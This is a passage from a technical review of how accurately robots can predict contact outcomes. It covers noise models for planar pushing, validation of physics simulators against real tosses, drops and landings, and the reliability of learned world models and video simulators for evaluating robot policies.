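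A constant σ² misleads because it averages steady and unsteady pushes together. Suppose half of a robot's pushes have a standard deviation of 0.2 mm and the other half 2 mm. A single standard deviation fitted to all of them would be about 1.4 mm. If a jar stands 3 mm beyond the expected stopping point, the constant model gives every push a 1.7% chance of hitting it. The real chance is 6.7% for an unsteady push and practically zero for a steady one. A check based on the constant model would underestimate the risk of the unsteady pushes by a factor of about four, and might reject harmless steady ones.

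Bauza and Rodriguez tested their predictions in two ways. The first, the *normalised mean square error*, measures how far the predicted average is from each observed result, regardless of the predicted spread. They added the errors for the three outputs, so always guessing the overall average would score about 3. The analytical model scored 0.72, the ordinary Gaussian process 0.38, and their own version, with variable noise, 0.37. Learning from data roughly halved the error, but the variable noise term added almost nothing to that improvement.

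Their model did better than the ordinary process on the second test, which measures how much probability a model assigned to what actually happened. On a logarithmic scale where lower is better, the ordinary process scored -2.82 and their model scored -3.73, so their model typically gave the observed results about two and a half times as much probability density.

Both learned models outperformed the analytical one after about 100 samples, each consisting of 0.2 seconds of pushing. Their improvement levelled off before 1,000 samples, which take about five minutes to collect. The robot must collect new data for each combination of object and surface.

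The predicted spread still did not match the measured spread closely. Bauza and Rodriguez compared the two on the 100-repeat data using the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two distributions match. The median divergence fell only from 5.74 with constant noise to 5.34 with variable noise. A model with the right spread would have about the same divergence if each of its three predicted averages were wrong by 1.9 standard deviations. Their model also uses a single bell curve at each step, which does not fit pushes whose outcomes split into groups.

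### Adding random friction to a physical model

A different approach keeps the equations of sliding but makes the friction in them random. *A Fast Stochastic Contact Model for Planar Pushing and Grasping* (Zhou, Bagnell and Mason, 2017) starts from the *limit surface*, the set of all combinations of force and torque that the table can exert on an object while it slides. The shape of the surface at the combination acting at a given moment gives the direction in which the object moves and turns.

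They fitted a smooth approximation of this surface to measured forces and motions. For each simulated push, they randomly drew a slightly different surface and a different coefficient for the contact between finger and object. One parameter controls how much the surfaces vary.

They first tested the model without randomness, on ten of the MIT objects and the three harder surfaces. Its average error was about 20% of the distance the object moved, counting both displacement and rotation. More training data made little difference. They thought this was probably because of random variation and changing surfaces.

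Zhou and colleagues simulated the 2,000 repeated pushes with the randomness switched on. The average and variance were similar to those measured on ABS, but the simulated results formed one bell curve, while the real ones formed several clusters. They suggested that friction had drifted as the surfaces wore.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the model on grasping. When a two-fingered gripper closes on an object, one finger usually touches it first and pushes it towards the other. The object may end up centred, off to one side, jammed at an angle or outside the grip. They closed a real gripper on small rectangular objects from 600 starting positions, and the spread of results matched the simulation well for two pressure patterns.

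In tests of a butterfly-shaped object from 900 starting positions, the model predicted many jams and grasps, but some of these gave way as the real gripper squeezed harder, and the object shot out. The squeezing had stored elastic energy, which the model leaves out because it treats objects as rigid and slow-moving. Randomly varying the friction can widen the range of outcomes such a model predicts, but it can't produce an outcome that the model's equations exclude.

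### How much of the spread is unavoidable

In *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, Ma and Rodriguez traced the clusters to a more specific cause than wear alone, which was that friction depended on the direction of the push across the plate. They found this by plotting the paths from the 2,000-push runs relative to the plate instead of the block. After each push, the robot had dragged the block back by a ring mounted off-centre, without restoring the block's orientation, so "straight ahead" pointed in a different direction across the plate from one push to the next.

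The dragging also made some starting orientations much more common than others. On ABS, the block settled into one orientation for about 150 pushes, then shifted to another and stayed there. Because the starting orientations were clustered, the results were too. In simulated plywood runs with direction-dependent friction, the block settled into a stable orientation within 50 pushes, wherever it began. With the same friction in every direction, all 500 simulated paths coincided when drawn from the block's starting position.

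Ma and Rodriguez then fitted a curve that predicts the result from the starting orientation. The table gives the standard deviation before this correction and the typical error after it. The displacement is the larger of the two components they measured.

| Surface | Rotation, before | Rotation, after | Displacement, before | Displacement, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plywood | 4.7° | 2.1° | 8.6 mm | 3.4 mm |
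| ABS | 3.2° | 3.0° | 5.3 mm | 3.2 mm |
| Delrin | 1.3° | 1.3° | 3.2 mm | 1.6 mm |
| Polyurethane | 4.5° | 1.1° | 11.4 mm | 1.6 mm |

On polyurethane, orientation explains most of the variation that had looked random. On ABS and Delrin, it explains little of the variation in rotation, probably because hundreds of pushes over the same spot had worn the plastic. Wear also explains an extra cluster on ABS, so Zhou and colleagues were partly right. These figures measure how well a curve fits past pushes, and a robot's predictions of new pushes would probably be somewhat less accurate.

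Bauza and Rodriguez argued that because their tracking system was so precise, the noise in their data came mainly from the pushing process. The reanalysis is consistent with this, since direction-dependent friction, though not random, is part of that process.

The argument from precise tracking is weaker for very small motions. In the 0.2 seconds covered by each plotted prediction, the rod moves 4 mm, and 10% of that is 0.4 mm, close to the tracker's stated accuracy. Sensor error could contribute to the spread of the pushes that vary least, but it cannot easily explain a spread of 40%, or why the spread depends so strongly on where the rod touches the block. Ma and Rodriguez did not reanalyse these short pushes, so it is unknown how much of the spread is due to direction.

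In *Omnipush*, Bauza, Alet and colleagues (2019) estimated the unavoidable error more directly. They built 250 objects from interchangeable aluminium sides, some with hidden weights, and pushed each one 250 times across an ABS plate. To see how accurate a model could get, they pushed five of the objects 2,500 times each and trained a separate neural network for each object. The remaining error was equivalent to 3.6 mm for a 5 cm push. The true limit could be lower, particularly because their networks ignored the object's orientation on the plate, which Ma and Rodriguez had found to matter.

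The benchmark's other models had much less data on each object:

| Test | One model for all objects | Model that adapts using 50 pushes of the new object |
|---|---|---|
| New objects from the same kit | 7.2 mm | 4.9 mm |
| Same kit on plywood | 7.3 mm | 6.2 mm |
| Heavier steel objects | 13.2 mm | 12.2 mm |

Always predicting the average result would give an error of 21.9 mm. For new objects from the kit, unavoidable variation could account for at most about a quarter of the single model's squared error and about half of the adaptive model's, and the rest comes from limitations of the models.

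The models' uncertainty estimates were also poor. On the steel objects, the adaptive model was slightly more accurate than the single model but gave worse probabilities. In their survey of robot pushing, *Let's Push Things Forward*, Stüber, Zito and Stolkin (2019) likewise found few models that carry over to new objects.

### Recent trials of grasping, insertion and placing

The robot trials published in 2025 and 2026 mostly test whether a method works, and many repeat each action only a few times. In *Pushing Everything Everywhere All At Once* (2025), a robot carried out one planned motion for each of three objects, and all three reached their goals. Even if these counted as three repeats of one task, a method that succeeds 37% of the time would succeed in all three about once in twenty sets of three. *Receding-Horizon Pushing with Composable Object-Centric Policies* (2026) is more informative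 because it reports 20 failures in 60 tabletop trials and sorts them by cause. But this total does not show whether an identical push would succeed again.

Grasping has a similar gap. In one set of trials in *Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, a GPT model chose the correct weight all ten times, but the robot completed the task only eight times. In the two failures, the weight slipped or fell because of how the robot gripped it. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 44% to 97%.

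*GraspFactory* (2025) comes closer to measuring variation, because its hardware tests include repeated attempts at the same five grasps on each part. A larger test of 720 grasps on eight objects uses many different grasps, so it measures how often generated grasps work, not how consistent each one is.

Insertion and placing studies often calculate the spread of outcomes instead of measuring it. *QBIT* (2025), an insertion benchmark, repeats each test in a simulator with random errors in the starting position, the arm's motion and the force readings. The variation in its results therefore depends on the errors its designers chose to include. *A Robust Placeability Metric for Model-Free Unified Pick-and-Place Reasoning* (2025) samples possible shapes and weight distributions for an object and calculates whether each one balances, which gives the probability that the object will stay still where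 the robot puts it. Someone would have to place real objects many times to learn whether a calculated 90% means nine successes in ten.

More repeats give a better estimate of the spread only if the system stays the same. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025) cites evidence that real robots drift over repeated motions, so the last trial may not be comparable with the first. The wear on the ABS plate at MIT is another example of the system changing.

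*Terminal Matters* (2026) learns the uncertainty of pushing from up to 1,000 random pushes per object, but still assumes that the object's orientation on the table doesn't change the effect of a push. In its real-world tests, each planner attempted each problem once.

### What bench trials leave out

The MIT robot was given each object's exact shape, located the object with markers before each push and moved it across a clean, flat plate with nothing else in the way. A household robot has to estimate shape and position from a camera. If it misplaces the contact point by a few millimetres, a push that was steady in the lab may fall in one of the unsteady regions that Bauza and Rodriguez mapped. Crumbs, a wet patch or a tablecloth, none of which were on the MIT surfaces, would also change the friction.

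For these reasons, the spread will usually be wider in a home than on the bench, but it could be narrower. Part of the spread at MIT came from wear after hundreds of pushes over the same spot and from the way the robot reset the block, and a single push in a kitchen may involve neither.

The steel shapes were also 13 mm thick and at least 9 cm across, so they could slide and turn but were too flat to fall over. Yu and colleagues left toppling for future work. Their data can help estimate how far the 30 cm box might slide off course, but include no examples of tipping.

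## How physics simulators compare with measured motion

A planner can use a physics simulator to predict whether a tall box will fall, which the MIT recordings cannot show. The simulator uses shapes, masses and friction coefficients to calculate how the robot and the objects will move, including in situations that nobody has recorded. Simulators approximate the contact laws to stay fast and stable, and several groups have compared the results with real tosses, drops and landings.

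### One time step through contact

A simulator advances time in short steps, such as one millisecond. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, describe what happens in each step. Suppose a 1 kg box is sliding across a table at 0.5 m/s, with μ at 0.5:

1. *Free motion.* The simulator calculates the velocity that each object would have at the end of the step if nothing touched it. Gravity would give the box a downward speed of 9.8 mm/s.
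2. *Collision detection.* It searches for shapes that touch or overlap. For each contact it finds the points involved, the size of the gap or overlap, and the direction perpendicular to the surfaces.
3. *Contact.* It calculates impulses that make the velocities obey the contact rules. The table has to supply 0.0098 newton-seconds upwards to stop the box from sinking. Friction can supply at most half of that, which slows the box to 0.4951 m/s.
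4. *Movement.* It moves the box at the new velocity for one millisecond, a distance of 0.495 mm.

The third stage uses the earlier impact equation, with the free velocity in place of the velocity before impact. The simulator applies this equation to resting, sliding and colliding objects alike, and does not calculate when within the step an impact happened. Beker, Geist and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* that other methods find the time of each impact and can be more accurate, but usually take too much computing time for robotics. With a one-millisecond step, the simulator will usually treat the falling phone's two corner impacts as simultaneous and lose their order.

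The second stage can also introduce errors. Beker and colleagues cite a comparison of eight ways to generate contact points, none of which gave correct results in every test. The contact stage cannot fix these errors because it takes the contact points as given.

### What Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet approximate

The third stage is the hardest. Calculating forces that obey all the contact rules can take too long, so most simulators relax at least one rule. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) tested three widely used simulators that relax the rules in different ways.

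*Drake*, in the version they tested, treats each contact as a stiff spring with damping. If two surfaces overlap by a depth δ, the normal force is

force = k × (1 + b × rate of overlap) × δ

where *k* is the stiffness and *b* controls how much energy the contact absorbs. The force is never negative. Objects have to overlap slightly before they push on each other. With the stiffness that best fitted the tests below, a 370 g cube balanced on one corner would sink about a third of a millimetre into the table. Drake also smooths Coulomb's law, so friction changes gradually with sliding speed instead of jumping when sliding starts.

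*MuJoCo* alters the rules to make the problem *convex*, which means a solver can reliably find its single best answer. It therefore predicts one outcome for the phone, where a set-valued model would keep several. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes two opposite errors that result. Objects under load sink into each other, and sliding objects exert forces across a gap. According to Le Lidec and colleagues, the gap is roughly the time step multiplied by μ and the sliding speed. For the box in the example, the gap would be 0.25 mm, or 2.5 mm with a time step of ten milliseconds.

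In a simulator with soft contact, how far an object sinks into a surface depends on a softness setting that reportedly has no physical justification and serves to make the calculation easier. The sinking can be large. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a simulated drop of the humanoid robot Atlas in which the robot sank tens of millimetres into the floor in MuJoCo but stayed above it in Dojo, a simulator that enforces hard contact.

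*Bullet* started as software for computer graphics. It keeps the rigid-body rules but solves them approximately, adjusting the force at one contact at a time while holding the others fixed. It stops after a set number of rounds, even if the forces are not yet consistent with one another, and uses a spring-like correction to push overlapping objects apart. Le Lidec and colleagues add that simulators of this type often replace the round friction cone with a four-sided pyramid. In the version they describe, friction along the diagonals can be up to 41% too strong, and a simulated cube that should slide straight drifts sideways.

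They tested these approximations by sliding a simulated cube across a plane and comparing its energy with the exact solution. MuJoCo's type of relaxation made the cube bounce and lose energy at the wrong rate. Only a solver for the full set of rules matched the exact solution closely. Smaller time steps reduce the error, and they note that researchers still disagree about whether the error matters for robotics.

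The contact forces a simulator computes can be less reliable than the motion, because different sets of forces at sticking contacts can produce the same motion, and the solver determines which set results. In the tests, solvers that handled one contact at a time added sideways forces that stretched the cube without moving it. Such forces alone are not a reliable way to predict whether a gripper will crush an object.

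### A cube tossed onto a table

Acosta and colleagues compared simulators with 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They started each simulation from the cube's measured position and velocity. For each simulator, they searched for the friction, stiffness and damping values that gave the smallest average error over all the tosses. The table gives the remaining errors, with standard deviations.

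| Simulator | Position error, as % of cube width | Rotation error | Best-fitting friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5 ± 8.2 | 16.5° ± 20.0° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1 ± 10.8 | 21.7° ± 21.4° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9 ± 8.9 | 16.5° ± 20.2° | 0.36 |

The position errors are about 1.4, 2.5 and 1.5 cm, which is good for an object that tumbles, bounces and slides. MuJoCo was the least accurate because its softer contacts lasted longer and absorbed energy more slowly. Tuning could correct this for a single toss, but no one setting corrected it for every toss.

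The standard deviations of the rotation errors are at least about as large as the averages. Since an error cannot be less than zero, most tosses must have errors below the average and a few must have very large ones. This happened because Drake and Bullet made the cube slightly less bouncy than it really was. The difference usually had little effect, but occasionally the real cube bounced and settled on a different face while the simulated one slid.

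One large error in every ten tosses could produce results close to those for Drake and Bullet. For example, if nine tosses in ten had a rotation error of 10 degrees and the tenth had an error of 75 degrees, the average would be 16.5 degrees and the standard deviation 19.5. Acosta and colleagues do not report the actual proportion of tosses with large errors.

All three simulators predicted some of the same tosses poorly. These tosses often involved an edge or corner striking the table with friction, but the group found no property that clearly separated them from the rest. A safety check would therefore not be able to identify them easily in advance.

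### Fitted friction and measured friction

The group measured friction directly by tilting the surface and found μ to be 0.18. None of the fitted values in the table matches this, and Bullet's is more than three times Drake's. The predictions were sensitive to friction, so imprecise fitting alone does not explain these differences. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each simulator may need its own value to compensate for effects that its contact model leaves out.

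A value that works for tosses can therefore fail elsewhere. Suppose the 30 cm box from the earlier example had the same friction against its table as the acrylic cube. A slow push tips it above a height of 5 cm divided by μ:

| Source of μ | μ | Height above which the box tips |
|---|---|---|
| Drake, fitted to tosses | 0.10 | 50 cm, so it never tips |
| Measured by tilting | 0.18 | 27.8 cm |
| MuJoCo, fitted to tosses | 0.22 | 22.7 cm |
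| Bullet, fitted to tosses | 0.36 | 13.9 cm |

A push at 20 cm slides the box with the measured friction but knocks it over with the friction value that worked best for cube tosses in Bullet.

### A robot landing from a jump

The second test used 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Acosta and colleagues started Drake and MuJoCo from Cassie's measured state just before landing and applied the motor torques recorded on the real robot. They then compared the simulated and measured motion over the next 50 milliseconds. They left out Bullet because it could not represent the inertia of the robot's motors and gearboxes.

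Both simulators closely reproduced the speeds of the hip, knee and ankle joints that carry most of the load, and the vertical speed of the pelvis. They matched the pelvis speed both during the impact and at its end. A wide range of stiffness and damping values worked about equally well. The main failures came when Cassie landed on the backs of its feet and twisted. In both simulators the feet touched the ground only at points, which cannot resist twisting as a real patch of rubber does.

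Acosta and colleagues conclude from the two tests that simulators reproduce the bulk motion of an impact and can be suitable for designing and verifying controllers. They also conclude that contact parameters don't need extensive tuning. The Cassie results support this well, since a walking controller depends on the overall motion of the legs and can correct small errors at the next step. A prediction about a tossed cube can't be corrected this way, so a small error in the bounce can make it wrong about which face lands upwards.

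### Six impact models and 1,718 drops

Better tuning can only help if some setting of the model gives the right answer. Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*, tested whether such a setting exists for six rigid-body models. Each model has two adjustable numbers, a friction coefficient and a *coefficient of restitution*, which sets how much objects bounce.

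A robot dropped a flat plastic object 2,000 times between two lubricated glass plates, which kept its motion in one plane. The robot held and released the object through the glass with magnets, and cameras recorded its motion 250 times a second. The recordings of 1,718 drops passed checks for tracking errors.

To fit a model, the group calculated the impulse the object received in each impact from its velocities before and after. They then looked for the friction and restitution values that brought the model's predicted impulse closest to the calculated one, first over a batch of 120 impacts and then for each impact separately.

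When fitted to the batch of drops, the six models gave friction coefficients between 0.06 and 0.12. A slow test on an inclined surface had given 0.3 for the same materials, but using that value made the predictions much worse. The value fitted to drops also reflects vibration, local denting and other effects that the models omit. Values for individual drops varied widely, partly because an impact that sticks gives only a minimum for the friction coefficient.

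Each of the six models could produce the measured impulse in only 36% to 46% of the drops, even when friction and restitution could take any permitted value. One reason is *back-spin*, in which the contact point reverses its sideways motion during the impact. In all six models, friction can stop that motion but cannot reverse it. An impulse just outside a model's range also counts as a miss, and measurement error can push it there, so these percentages do not show how many predictions were badly wrong.

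The Whittaker model gave the best prediction in 31% of drops and the worst in 30%. The Anitescu-Potra model gave the best in 25% and never the worst, so it would be the safer choice for a robot that has to use a single model.

### Newer simulators and soft objects

Many newer simulators run thousands of scenes at once on graphics processors, but they often use contact laws from older engines. According to *ComFree-Sim* (2026), which introduces a new contact solver, MJX and MJWarp build on MuJoCo, and Isaac Gym and Isaac Sim build on PhysX, an engine originally developed for games and animation.

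In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared seven of these newer simulators with a real collision. They rolled a steel ball down a slope into a stack of 27 cubes and recorded where the cubes were after five seconds. They did this 16 times and simulated 16 copies of the scene with measured sizes, masses, friction and bounce. They then calculated how far, on average, the simulated cubes would have to move to match the real pattern of positions. The best two simulators, ManiSkill and MJX, had average distances of 2.5 and 4.0 cm.

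This measure can match any simulated cube to any real one, so it can miss errors in where a particular cube went. Even a perfect simulator would not score zero, because two sets of 16 real collisions would differ somewhat.

Some of the simulators gave different results from identical starting conditions. Parallel processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding, and a collision can magnify the difference. The resulting spread comes from computer arithmetic and does not measure how much real outcomes vary, although it may look like process variability.

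Soft objects such as cloth and foam are harder to simulate because they change shape as they move. In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded about 1,560 trials covering 22 kinds of experiment, from balls and sliding blocks to rope, cloth and foam. They measured material properties in separate tests and entered them into the simulators Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, leaving the other settings at their defaults. They simulated 14 of the 22 kinds of experiment, and no simulator was accurate on all 14. The largest errors came from sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and the deformation of solid foam or rubber.

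Tuning the simulator settings might have reduced these errors. But using separately measured properties is a fairer test of whether a simulator can predict how an unfamiliar object will move, because the settings do not depend on the motion being predicted.

### Finding parameters from touch and video

A household robot rarely has measured properties to enter into a simulator, but it can adjust the simulator until the predictions match its sensor readings. In *Stable Object Placement Under Geometric Uncertainty via Differentiable Contact Dynamics*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) did this while a robot arm set objects down. Their simulator is *differentiable*, meaning it also calculates how a small change in a parameter would change the predicted forces.

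The robot starts with ten guesses about an unknown shape or position. For each guess, it simulates the last five time steps and compares the predicted forces and torques with those measured at the wrist. It shifts each guess in the direction that reduces the mismatch, then acts on the guess that fits best. The group tested this on a cube held at an unknown angle, a cube with an uneven base, and a narrow pillar in an uncertain place, in ten cases each. The average error at release was smaller than with either a random-sampling method that used 50 guesses or a rule that lowered the object until it touched something. The robot also placed a full cup of coffee on a saucer without spilling it.

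Each action took an average of 3.36 seconds to compute, so the robot had to pause. The method also estimates only geometry and assumes calibration has dealt with other errors. Because its information comes from contact forces, it can improve the rest of a placement after the first touch but cannot help a check that must approve that touch beforehand.

Video can provide information earlier if the robot has already seen the object move. Wang, Feng and colleagues describe IRIS, a dataset that pairs real videos with the equations and parameters a program should recover from them. Its friction and damping values come from fits to the recorded motion, and its collision value is an effective quantity rather than a measured contact property. As with the cube tosses, a value that reproduces one motion may therefore not predict another.

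When a robot cannot find the right parameter values, developers can use *domain randomisation*, which runs a simulation repeatedly with different values. They often use it to train controllers that tolerate errors in the model. Acosta and colleagues say that it works best when the ranges are small and the rest of the model is accurate, and that developers rarely vary contact parameters other than friction. Like the random friction in the pushing models, domain randomisation cannot produce a result that the equations exclude. Each of the six impact models excluded more than half of the measured drops.

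### Success rates in simulation and reality

Many recent studies run the same *policy*, a trained controller that turns camera images into motor commands, in simulation and on a real robot, and compare how often it succeeds. This is a less demanding test than checking whether the simulator predicts each motion. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation *r*, which is 1 when the simulated and real success rates, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line.

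Simulators do well by this measure. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 across three tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real attempts, with less certain results for opening and closing things. *X2Real* (2026) also reports 0.96 for general tasks, but the figure fell to 0.74 when three precision tasks were included. In one of these, placing glasses on a wooden shelf, the policy succeeded in 70% of real attempts but no simulated ones.

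Simulated and real success rates can be highly correlated and still differ. If three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in simulation but 60%, 50% and 40% of the time in reality, the correlation *r* is exactly 1. There is no standard correction for the difference, because its size and direction vary. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy did better in simulation, by 9 to 31 percentage points. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 points too low for most policies, and in *GSWorld* (2025) it was too low by an average of 9 points for one policy and 11.5 for the other.

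*SO-101 Bench* also compared individual attempts, which is closer to what a safety check needs. The simulated and real attempts had the same outcome 56% to 91% of the time, depending on the policy. In 57 of the 67 disagreements, the simulated attempt succeeded and the real one failed. A check that approved plans because they worked in this simulator would have approved those failures. One cause was that the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot knocked it out of place more easily.

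Success rates also depend on more than contact. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) tested policies that push a T-shaped block. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.91 with matched camera colours and unadjusted physics, but only 0.53 with adjusted physics and unmatched colours. A policy can also correct its mistakes, so success rates can be similar even when the contacts differ. In *X2Real*, one policy usually managed to put a spoon in a bowl both in simulation and on the real robot, but it sometimes needed several attempts in simulation and only one on the real robot.

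*MANIGUARD* (2026) measured safety directly, by counting the attempts that completed a task without breaking a safety rule. Across 12 combinations of policy and test condition, the simulated and real rates of safe success had a correlation of 0.88. The paper concludes that simulation can predict which policy is safer, but not how unsafe a policy is. Simulation is therefore enough to choose between two policies, but not to decide whether either may work next to a person.

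### Average agreement and rare outcomes

A simulator can correctly predict how often a failure occurs but be wrong about which actions cause it. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 pushes, of which 20 topple the box. A simulator also predicts 20 topples, but only five of those pushes actually topple the box. The predicted and measured toppling rates are the same, and the simulator is correct for 970 of the 1,000 pushes. However, a check that relies on it would approve 15 of the 20 pushes that topple the box.

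This can happen because most pushes are far from the boundary between sliding and toppling, so the average error mostly reflects cases where a small error in friction or bounce does not change the outcome. The rare topples are more likely to lie close to the boundary, where the same small error changes the outcome.

Small trials make the problem harder to notice. *MANIGUARD* ran 30 attempts for each combination, more than many robot studies do. But a robot would need about 300 attempts with no bad outcomes to show with 95% confidence that the chance of one is below 1%.

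A planner can check for a nearby boundary between outcomes by simulating the same push from many slightly different starting states and checking whether the result changes. This works only if the simulator puts the boundary in roughly the right place. With the friction value that best fitted the cube tosses, Bullet would put the box's tipping height at half its real value.

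## How well learned world models predict contact

A physics simulator uses the box's shape, weight and friction to calculate whether a push will topple it. A learned forward model, or *world model*, has to learn from examples which pushes make the box slide and which topple it. Most recent world models are neural networks trained on recordings of robots or people handling things. They can work from camera images without a measured friction coefficient, which makes them attractive for a kitchen full of objects that nobody has measured. However, they are much better at predicting how the robot's arm will move than how the objects it touches will behave.

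### From one prediction to a whole plan

The simplest kind of world model predicts the next state. In a typical version, which Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) tested in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, the network receives the last 16 states of an object and outputs its velocity one time step later. Training adjusts the network to reduce the *mean squared error*, the average of

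(actual next velocity − predicted next velocity)²

The software multiplies the predicted velocity by the time step to get the next position. To predict further ahead, it feeds each prediction back into the network as if it were a measurement, producing a series of predictions called a *rollout*. In these tests, 50 steps covered about a third of a second. Some other models skip the intermediate steps and predict the result of a whole skill.

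A video model predicts images instead. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a version of Google DeepMind's video generator Veo 2 that its developers trained further on robot recordings. The model compresses images into shorter numerical codes. It predicts future frames by starting from random codes and removing the noise in stages, guided by the current camera image and the robot's planned poses. It then turns the codes back into video.

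A third kind predicts the codes without producing images. *V-JEPA 2*, for example, predicts how its internal code for the scene will change if the robot carries out a proposed series of actions. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) describes this as a stronger basis for control than generating video, but notes that nothing in the model explicitly enforces friction limits, mass or contact mechanics.

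To test a policy inside a video model, the software shows the policy a starting image. The policy chooses an action, the model generates the images that follow, and the policy uses those images to choose its next action. Errors in the images can therefore change the robot's behaviour as well as the scene. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) notes that the same policy may take different actions in different world models.

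### Why a sudden stop is hard to learn

*ContactNets* (Pfrommer, Halm and Posa, 2020) illustrates the difficulty of predicting contact with a small weight thrown upwards from a height of 1 m. A network has to predict the weight's velocity one second later. If the weight starts at 3.90 m/s, it has already hit the floor and stopped. If it starts at 3.91 m/s, it is still just above the floor, falling at 5.9 m/s. A change of 0.01 m/s in the input therefore changes the correct answer by 5.9 m/s. Standard training favours smooth curves, so the network predicts a gradual change instead of a sudden jump.

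Measurement noise adds a second problem. Near the step, the same measured starting speed will sometimes lead to a stop and sometimes to a fall. If a fraction *p* of the examples stop, the prediction *y* that minimises the squared error

p × (0 − y)² + (1 − p) × (−5.9 − y)²

is the average, −5.9 × (1 − p). When half the examples stop, the network predicts a weight falling at about 3 m/s, which never happens near the step. The same averaging produces the leaning box that no real push leaves behind. Video generators like Veo largely avoid this averaging because they produce one possible future at a time. They can still produce the wrong futures, or produce the right ones in the wrong proportions.

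Parmar and colleagues measured how much harder learning becomes as contact gets stiffer. They simulated tosses of a 10 cm cube in MuJoCo at three levels of stiffness and added noise of roughly a millimetre and a degree to the recorded positions and angles. They tuned a network separately for each level. They also ran the simulator from the noisy starting states, which shows how much error comes from the noise alone.

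| Contact setting | How far the cube sinks into the ground | Simulator's position error, as % of cube width | Simulator's rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 40 mm | 2.9 | 2.8° |
| Medium | 26 mm | 3.6 | 3.3° |
| Hard | 12 mm | 4.3 | 4.0° |

Noise causes only slightly more error when contact is hard than when it is soft. The learned models' errors were at least ten times as large as the simulator's, and they grew as contact became stiffer. Over 50 steps, networks trained on 5,000 tosses with hard contact predicted less accurately than networks trained on 50 tosses with soft contact.

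More data also helped less for hard contact. Parmar and colleagues measured how much worse each network did on new examples than on its training examples. Increasing the training data from 50 tosses to 5,000 shrank this gap more than 100-fold for soft and medium contact, but less than 10-fold for hard contact.

The experiment used one simulated cube and no robot. Real contact is probably harder to learn, because real objects usually dent too little to see. Even the "hard" cube sank 12 mm into the ground. The "hard" setting was close to MuJoCo's default, so a learned model that does well in a simulator with default settings may do worse on real objects.

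### Learning the shape and calculating the impact

In ContactNets, a network learns the distance between the object and the ground in any position, along with the friction. These quantities usually change smoothly, even when the velocity jumps at impact. A standard contact solver then calculates the impact from them, so the network doesn't have to learn the jump itself.

Training such a model by comparing its predicted motion with the recorded motion would bring the jump back, because a tiny change in the estimated floor height can turn a predicted miss into a hit. Pfrommer and colleagues instead check whether any permitted impulse could explain the recording. For the falling weight, the recorded velocities give the impulse F that it actually received. If φ is the distance between the weight's recorded final position and the estimated floor, the penalty is the smallest value of

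φ²λ² + (F − λ)²

over all impulses λ ≥ 0. The first term penalises a force that acts across a gap, and the second penalises an impulse that does not match the recording. The minimum is at λ = F/(1 + φ²), where the penalty equals F²φ²/(1 + φ²). It is zero when the estimated floor height is right and rises smoothly on either side, so ordinary training methods can find the answer. For objects that move in three dimensions, the full method also penalises overlap and friction that does not oppose sliding.

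Pfrommer and colleagues tested ContactNets on 570 real tosses of an acrylic cube. After training on 32 tosses, it predicted position at least about as well as an ordinary network trained on 256, and rotation better. In the ordinary network's predictions, the cube sank into the table by an average of more than 20% of its width, or 2 cm, and often kept moving after the real one had stopped. With the better version of ContactNets, the cube sank by an average of just under 2% of its width. Sinking also makes later predictions worse, because the network learned from real recordings, which never show a cube inside a table.

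This accuracy depends on the assumptions that objects are rigid and do not bounce, and the method must be given their mass and the forces other than contact. The better version of the method also started with a rough description of the cube's corners. The six rigid-body models in the earlier drop tests could each reproduce fewer than half of the measured impacts, and learning the shape more accurately would not fix that kind of error. The tests also used markers to track a single cube, so they do not show how well the method would work on a cluttered table seen through an ordinary camera.

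### Ranking robot policies in generated video

Since 2025, most tests of video models have measured how well they predict how often a policy will succeed, not exactly where an object will end up. Developers want to predict success rates because real trials are slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one evaluation that took 100 hours of human work for 2,500 attempts.

Google DeepMind's Veo study is one of the largest, with more than 1,600 real trials. It tested eight versions of a policy on a two-armed robot in five tasks, such as putting grapes in a box compartment or a snack bar in a lunch bag. For familiar scenes, the team ran each policy in the video model from 80 combinations of starting scene and instruction, and people judged whether each eight-second video showed success. The predicted success rates ranked the policies in roughly the right order and rose with the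 real rates, but were too low.

The team then used an image editor to change the scenes and recreated the changes with real objects. For the strongest policy, Veo correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would matter least, a new background would matter more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up would matter most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but this estimate is imprecise because it is based on only a handful of conditions.

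The study also measured ranking mistakes. For each condition, it took the largest real difference in success rate between that condition and any other that Veo wrongly ranked above or below it. These differences averaged 0.06, so the mistakes involved conditions with similar success rates.

Veo also exposed some unsafe behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop with scissors still on the keyboard when told to close it. The team saw the same behaviour in real tests with props. Both examples depend mainly on where the robot moves, which a video model can predict without information about the forces involved, so they do not show that the model could distinguish a harmless touch from an injury.

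Other studies also find that video models can often rank policies:

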